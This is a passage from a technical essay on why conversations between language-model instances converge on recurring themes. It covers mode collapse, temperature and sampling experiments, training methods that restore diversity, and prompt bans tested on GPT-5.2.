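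A developer's rules may remove themes as well as add them. Another forum writer gave DeepSeek V3 1,000 long conversations and asked after each one what it was feeling. The answers fell into five groups, one of them sensual. The sensual group was missing when the writer repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, possibly because Google restricts explicit content more tightly. But the conversations also helped predict which of DeepSeek's five groups an answer would fall into, with a score of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

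Even one set of weights can have several end states. In the comments on *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a reader described running GPT-4o in the same set-up as the other models, where the instances wrote longer and longer plans for involving stakeholders in educational AI. The reader also posted an exchange between GPT-4o and a mystical character called Fi, in which GPT-4o wrote about silence, breath and sanctuary. GPT-4o hadn't been given a character to play and couldn't see Fi's description, so it must have picked up the style from Fi's messages. The model's favorite theme therefore depends on the conversation so far.

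### How much narrowing can explain

On this evidence, the shared context best explains why so many models begin by talking about themselves. Rewards and other features of training better explain why one model then writes project plans, another writes about cosmic unity and a third comments on the conversation. Narrowing can explain how a theme that a model slightly favors comes to dominate nearly every conversation. It may also make thanks and farewells more likely because they use stock wording, although this is based on a calculation, not an experiment.

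How much narrowing contributes to a given theme is measurable in principle. Researchers could let a base model and its tuned version each continue several hundred conversations between two AIs, using the same plain transcript format, and sort the results by theme. If tuning only sharpened the base model's choices, the log-odds between any two themes i and j would follow

log(qᵢ/qⱼ) = γ log(pᵢ/pⱼ)

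where p is a theme's share in the base model and q its share in the tuned one. Plotted against each other, the two sets of log-odds would form a straight line through zero with slope γ. A theme well above the line would need another cause, such as a reward or unusually uniform wording. In the first table, the shares raised to the power 8 lie exactly on such a line, while the strong reward lifts D far above it, even though both columns have the same entropy.

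## What happens when variety is restored or the theme is forbidden

If a narrow distribution makes self-dialogues converge, restoring some variety should make them converge later or less often. If narrowing also determines the theme, forbidding the most common theme should lead the model to produce the next most probable one. Researchers have several ways to restore variety, but they have tested most of them only on single responses. Experiments that forbid or replace a theme are fewer and more informal.

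### Changes during the conversation

Raising the temperature makes the probabilities of possible next tokens more even without retraining, so it should break loops and make themes change more often. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports a test of whether it breaks loops, using two small base models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, on 40 prompts at twelve temperatures. Higher temperatures ended the loops, but raising them further made the text incoherent. For a typical prompt, only two of the twelve temperatures, both between 0.6 and 0.9, avoided both problems. For two prompts in GPT-2 and five in Pythia, no temperature did. The test measured surprise and repetition, not meaning, so even the text that passed may not make sense.

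When the models always chose the most probable token, loops nearly always became harder to leave between the second and sixth repetition, though in most loops the difficulty then leveled off. A higher temperature should therefore reduce repetition in a self-dialogue more if it is used from the start than if it is introduced after the instances have begun repeating themselves.

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* covers conversations among three instances with no assigned topic, at temperatures from 0 to 2. With Phi-4, raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary about 36-fold. Yet the average distance between the embeddings of separate conversations, a measure of how much they differ, fell from 0.45 to 0.02. This is probably because much of the text at temperature 2 was nonsense, and an embedding model places long stretches of nonsense close together. Slocum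 and colleagues saw many non-words from a tuned model at a temperature of only 1.4. The Phi-4 result is therefore weak evidence about themes, though it shows that a wider choice of words need not bring a wider choice of subjects.

Temperature was one of thirteen interventions in that study. The researchers also changed the prompts and personas, removed the memory of earlier rounds, mixed models from different companies, and suppressed sycophancy by adjusting the models' internal activity. In some runs, they introduced unrelated outside material every 30 rounds, an approach that *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* had listed as unexplored. None of the thirteen reliably restored diversity. Reinforcement learning that rewarded varied output made separate conversations differ more, but only because each degenerated into its own repetitive nonsense.

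These results count against the idea that a modest increase in variety prevents convergence, though less strongly than the number of interventions suggests. Most conditions had only three runs, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The study also measured diversity within a conversation as distance from the first ten rounds. In the longest conversations, that distance averaged only 0.19 over the last 500 of 1,000 rounds, so the models stayed close to where they began. Claude Opus 4's path from a greeting to cosmic unity and silence would probably cover much more distance and could count as diverse by this measure.

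The interventions also left most of post-training in place. Even the "uncensored" models in the study were versions hobbyists had fine-tuned to refuse less, not base models. A single instance that kept continuing its own text showed a similar slowdown, so the effect may not require a conversation. The researchers suspect the slowdown comes from feeding a model its own output, which is closer to the plain-repetition explanation than to mode collapse.

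### Asking for several answers

Verbalized Sampling, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, changes only the request. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, one asks for five jokes and the probability of each. A collapsed model's most probable answer to the first request is one particular joke, but its most probable answer to the second is a varied list. Zhang and colleagues report that the method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Their average scores for semantic diversity, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

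| Task | One response per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Much of the gain comes from asking for a list. A list without probabilities accounts for nearly 90% of the improvement for jokes and about 60% for stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise finds that the stated probabilities add little. On a set of simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the answers when asked for up to 100 without probabilities, and 87% with Verbalized Sampling. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%.

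Of the methods for restoring variety, this one has come closest to being tested in self-dialogue. Zhang and colleagues had a model play someone whom GPT-4.1 was trying to persuade to donate to charity. At each turn, the model wrote several possible replies, and software picked one at random or according to the probabilities the model had given. In some of the dialogues, GPT-4.1 played both parts. The replies became more varied, and the donations came closer to those people had made in the same situation. In the example the researchers describe, the dialogue also ended with more substance and fewer repetitive pleasantries.

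One would expect that result if narrowness at each turn contributes to endless farewells. But the dialogues had a task, a persona and a natural end, and only one side used the method. In an open self-dialogue, the candidate replies would also depend on the conversation so far. After ten rounds of goodbyes, a list of five likely replies may contain only goodbyes. The method should therefore have the most effect on the first few messages, when several themes are still likely.

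### Changes to training

Soft Preference Learning is Slocum and colleagues' method of weighting the two parts of the KL penalty separately. It keeps β for closeness to the reference model and gives entropy its own weight, α. The optimum is then

π_new(y) ∝ π_tuned(y)^(β/α)

where π_tuned is the optimum of ordinary preference training. The ratio α/β acts as a temperature on whole responses. The warm closing line that 55% of raters prefer, for example, appears 88% of the time after ordinary training with β = 0.1. A ratio of 2 lowers this to 73%, and a ratio of 10 brings it back to 55%.

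Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with ratios from 1 to 11. At the same quality, it gave more varied responses than a DPO model at a higher token temperature, on all nine combinations of quality and diversity measures they tried. Quality fell at high ratios, but the text never became mostly nonsense.

Unlike token temperature, the method preserves the ranking of complete responses by probability. It can still change the ranking of themes, because flattening favors themes with many wordings, just as sharpening favors those with few. If 60% of a model's replies are farewells, spread evenly over 10 wordings, and 40% are philosophy, spread evenly over 1,000, a ratio of 2 reduces farewells to about 11%, although each farewell is still more likely than any single philosophical reply. In self-dialogue, the method should therefore weaken convergence and reduce formulaic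 endings in particular.

GX-Chen and colleagues leave the penalty alone and change the rewards. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, they use the fact that two responses a and b are equally likely at the optimum when

r(a) + β log π_ref(a) = r(b) + β log π_ref(b)

GX-Chen and colleagues' method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, gives rare good responses just enough extra reward to satisfy this condition. If one good answer is 99 times as likely as another under the reference model and β is 0.02, the rarer one needs about 0.09 in extra reward. They report more diversity with no loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

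The method makes all good responses equally likely, which removes the reference model's preferences among them. A theme that dominates self-dialogue only because the base model favored it should then lose its advantage, but a theme that scores well when the alternatives don't would persist. The result would also depend on whether the reward model still scores thanks as a good response after many rounds of it.

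Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, begin their intervention in pretraining. Before each passage of training text, they insert short tags describing its topic, setting, people and other content. During SFT, the model still sees tags but is trained to predict only the response, not the tags. Given a request, the finished model first writes its own tags, then a response that fits them. It therefore chooses what to write about roughly as a base model would, but writes as an assistant would.

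In stories by models with 2.5 billion parameters, ordinary SFT lowered semantic entropy from 8.56 to 6.88. The tagged model scored 8.30, recovering about 85% of the loss with almost no change in accuracy on standard tests. The gain depended on the tags, since entropy fell to 7.01 when the same model answered without writing them first. The experiment included no preference training, so it tested only the narrowing caused by SFT.

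A self-dialogue with such a model would be informative because the model would output a tag for its chosen topic before each message. If SFT draws conversations toward a theme, that theme should become less common in the tags. If the tags still converge during the conversation, the context must be the cause, because the model learned to predict tags from the preceding text. No one appears to have published self-dialogues with models trained by any of these three methods.

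### Forbidding the theme

*models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes February 2026 experiments meant to keep GPT-5.2 away from its usual frameworks and project plans. The instructions contained nine prohibitions, including bans on designing systems, numbering versions, writing code, making decision trees and discussing how AI systems think. They ended with a request to talk naturally, as a person would. The opening prompt let the instances discuss whatever they wanted.

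The two instances began by discussing people whose calendars are full but whose days all feel the same. By turn 22, one was asking the other to describe a hypothetical person by choosing one word from each of two short lists, so that it could recommend one ten-minute task. The last message was a procedure for writing a rough paragraph, with a set opening phrase, a required concrete noun and a list of banned hedging words. The instances had returned to building procedures, although the subject was now everyday work.

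The ban removed particular forms, such as code and numbered versions, but the instances still turned their subject into a problem, offered options and asked for a choice. This doesn't look like a model moving to its second most probable theme, which is what simple narrowing over a list of themes would predict. Narrowing over styles of reply could predict it. However, this is only one published conversation, and the list of prohibitions may have kept frameworks in the context. A control run could test this by asking for natural conversation without naming anything forbidden.

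### Fixed topics and a human role

Under the same ban, GPT-5.2 did keep to a topic when given one. In three runs that began with an instruction to talk about climbing, the instances discussed climbing throughout, in technical detail. They traced how a climber's body starts to swing away from the wall, the feet then slip, and the hand tires before the climber can correct the problem. By the late turns, they were analyzing these chains of failure much as GPT-5.2 normally analyzes a system.

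The ban also seems to have changed whether the instances presented themselves as climbers. In the run that ended in the loop about gym grades, which had no ban, they explained that they didn't climb, but under the ban they described their own habits on the wall. The subject, the character and the exact loop all depended on the prompt, while the diagnostic style persisted. The two set-ups differed in several instructions, so the experiment can't show which one prevented the loop.

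The debates that Ko and Geiping ran also drifted into pleasantries despite their assigned topics. In one about school uniforms, Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini kept calling each other's dedication or commitment inspiring, in nearly the same sentence structure.

When one instance played a human user, such as the bored office worker, the themes changed with the role, but Grok still escalated and Claude still drew out its goodbyes. Playing a user should have brought the conversation closer to the exchanges that assistants learn from. The same model wrote both parts, though, so this doesn't show how a real person would have changed the conversation.

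### Training toward one side

Changing the prompt may fail to change a dialogue's theme because training has made the alternatives harder to elicit. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) distinguish default collapse, in which a model favors one perspective when the prompt doesn't ask for any, from steerability loss, in which it also fails to adopt another perspective when instructed to. A model can show default collapse without steerability loss.

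The researchers used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two answers, which expressed opposite sides of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model toward each side and tested both copies on questions they had not seen. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1.

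Early in the first pass through the SFT data, the models began answering nearly all neutral questions with the trained side. With further training, they also stopped following instructions to take the other side. A weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model made this worse under both RLHF and DPO.

In most of these failures, the models could also no longer recognize which answer expressed the requested view. When Dierking and colleagues trained the final Llama models on recognition questions alone, both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models largely kept their trained default. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, which may explain part of the recovery.

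GPT-5.2's return to procedures could involve a similar failure. If post-training strongly rewarded structured help, the model may not classify a ten-minute task with two menus as the kind of system its instructions forbid. One could test this by showing the late messages to a fresh instance and asking whether they break the rules. If it identifies the violations, the problem has another cause, such as an instruction losing influence as the conversation grows.

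The timing fits a partial loss of steerability better than a complete one, which would have been visible in the first message. An instruction that works in 95% of messages will look reliable when tested on single responses, but over 22 messages the chance of at least one lapse is about 68%. The lapse then becomes part of the context that later messages continue.

The multiple-choice results may not apply directly to self-dialogue. Dierking and colleagues trained on one value at a time, with a signal that always pushed in the same direction, whereas developers combine many goals. When the models answered in their own words, steerability declined later than in multiple choice, and some models could still argue for a view after they stopped selecting the matching answer. The questions also had two opposing sides, while a self-dialogue has many possible themes and GPT-5.2's instructions mostly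 listed what to avoid. GPT-5.2 stayed on climbing when told to, so any loss of steerability must affect its style more than its choice of subject.

### Separating entropy from ranking

None of these experiments separates how narrow a model is from which theme it favors. A higher temperature can change both, and a ban or a new topic changes the favorite without controlling the entropy. A cleaner design would vary the two independently, using four versions of the same model:

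| Version | Consciousness | Stories | Science | Plans | Entropy of the theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, favors consciousness | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1.85 bits |
| Narrow, favors consciousness | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 1.28 bits |
| Broad, favors plans | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 1.85 bits |
| Narrow, favors plans | 1% | 8% | 27% | 64% | 1.28 bits |

Cubing the shares in each broad version and rescaling them gives the narrow version below it, so the ranking stays the same. Reversing the order of the shares changes the ranking but not the entropy.

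Dierking and colleagues provide a tool that could produce such versions. Their stance-distribution matching lets developers set how often each perspective should appear. In the exact solution, the probability of a response y that expresses perspective s becomes

π_new(y) = π(y) × p_new(s)/p_old(s)

where p_old and p_new are the shares of that perspective before and after the change. All responses within a perspective keep their relative probabilities. With themes in place of perspectives, the method could change the theme without changing how the model writes about it. So far, its only test is a preliminary one with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, in which the shares moved closer to the target.

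The entropy of complete replies needs a separate check, because it also depends on how much variety each theme contains:

H(reply) = H(theme) + Σ p(s) H(reply | s)

If plans vary less in wording than reflections on consciousness do, swapping how often the two themes occur lowers the total entropy even though the entropy of the theme is unchanged. Researchers would have to choose themes with similarly varied wording or adjust for the difference.

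If narrowness causes convergence, both narrow versions should settle sooner, and on fewer end states, than both broad ones. If the favored theme determines the end state, the first two versions should end in consciousness and the other two in plans. Both explanations could be true. If all four versions ended in thanks and silence, neither narrowness nor the initially favored theme would explain that ending, and the cause would have to lie in how each message leads to the next.

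A version that needs no training would take less compute. At each turn, a program could generate many candidate replies, sort them by theme, draw a theme using the adjusted probabilities, and pick a random reply with that theme. Rare themes would be a problem, because a theme with a 1% share appears in only about 18% of batches of 20 candidates. The program could adjust only the first message to test how long a starting theme lasts. It could then adjust every message to test what repeated narrowing adds.
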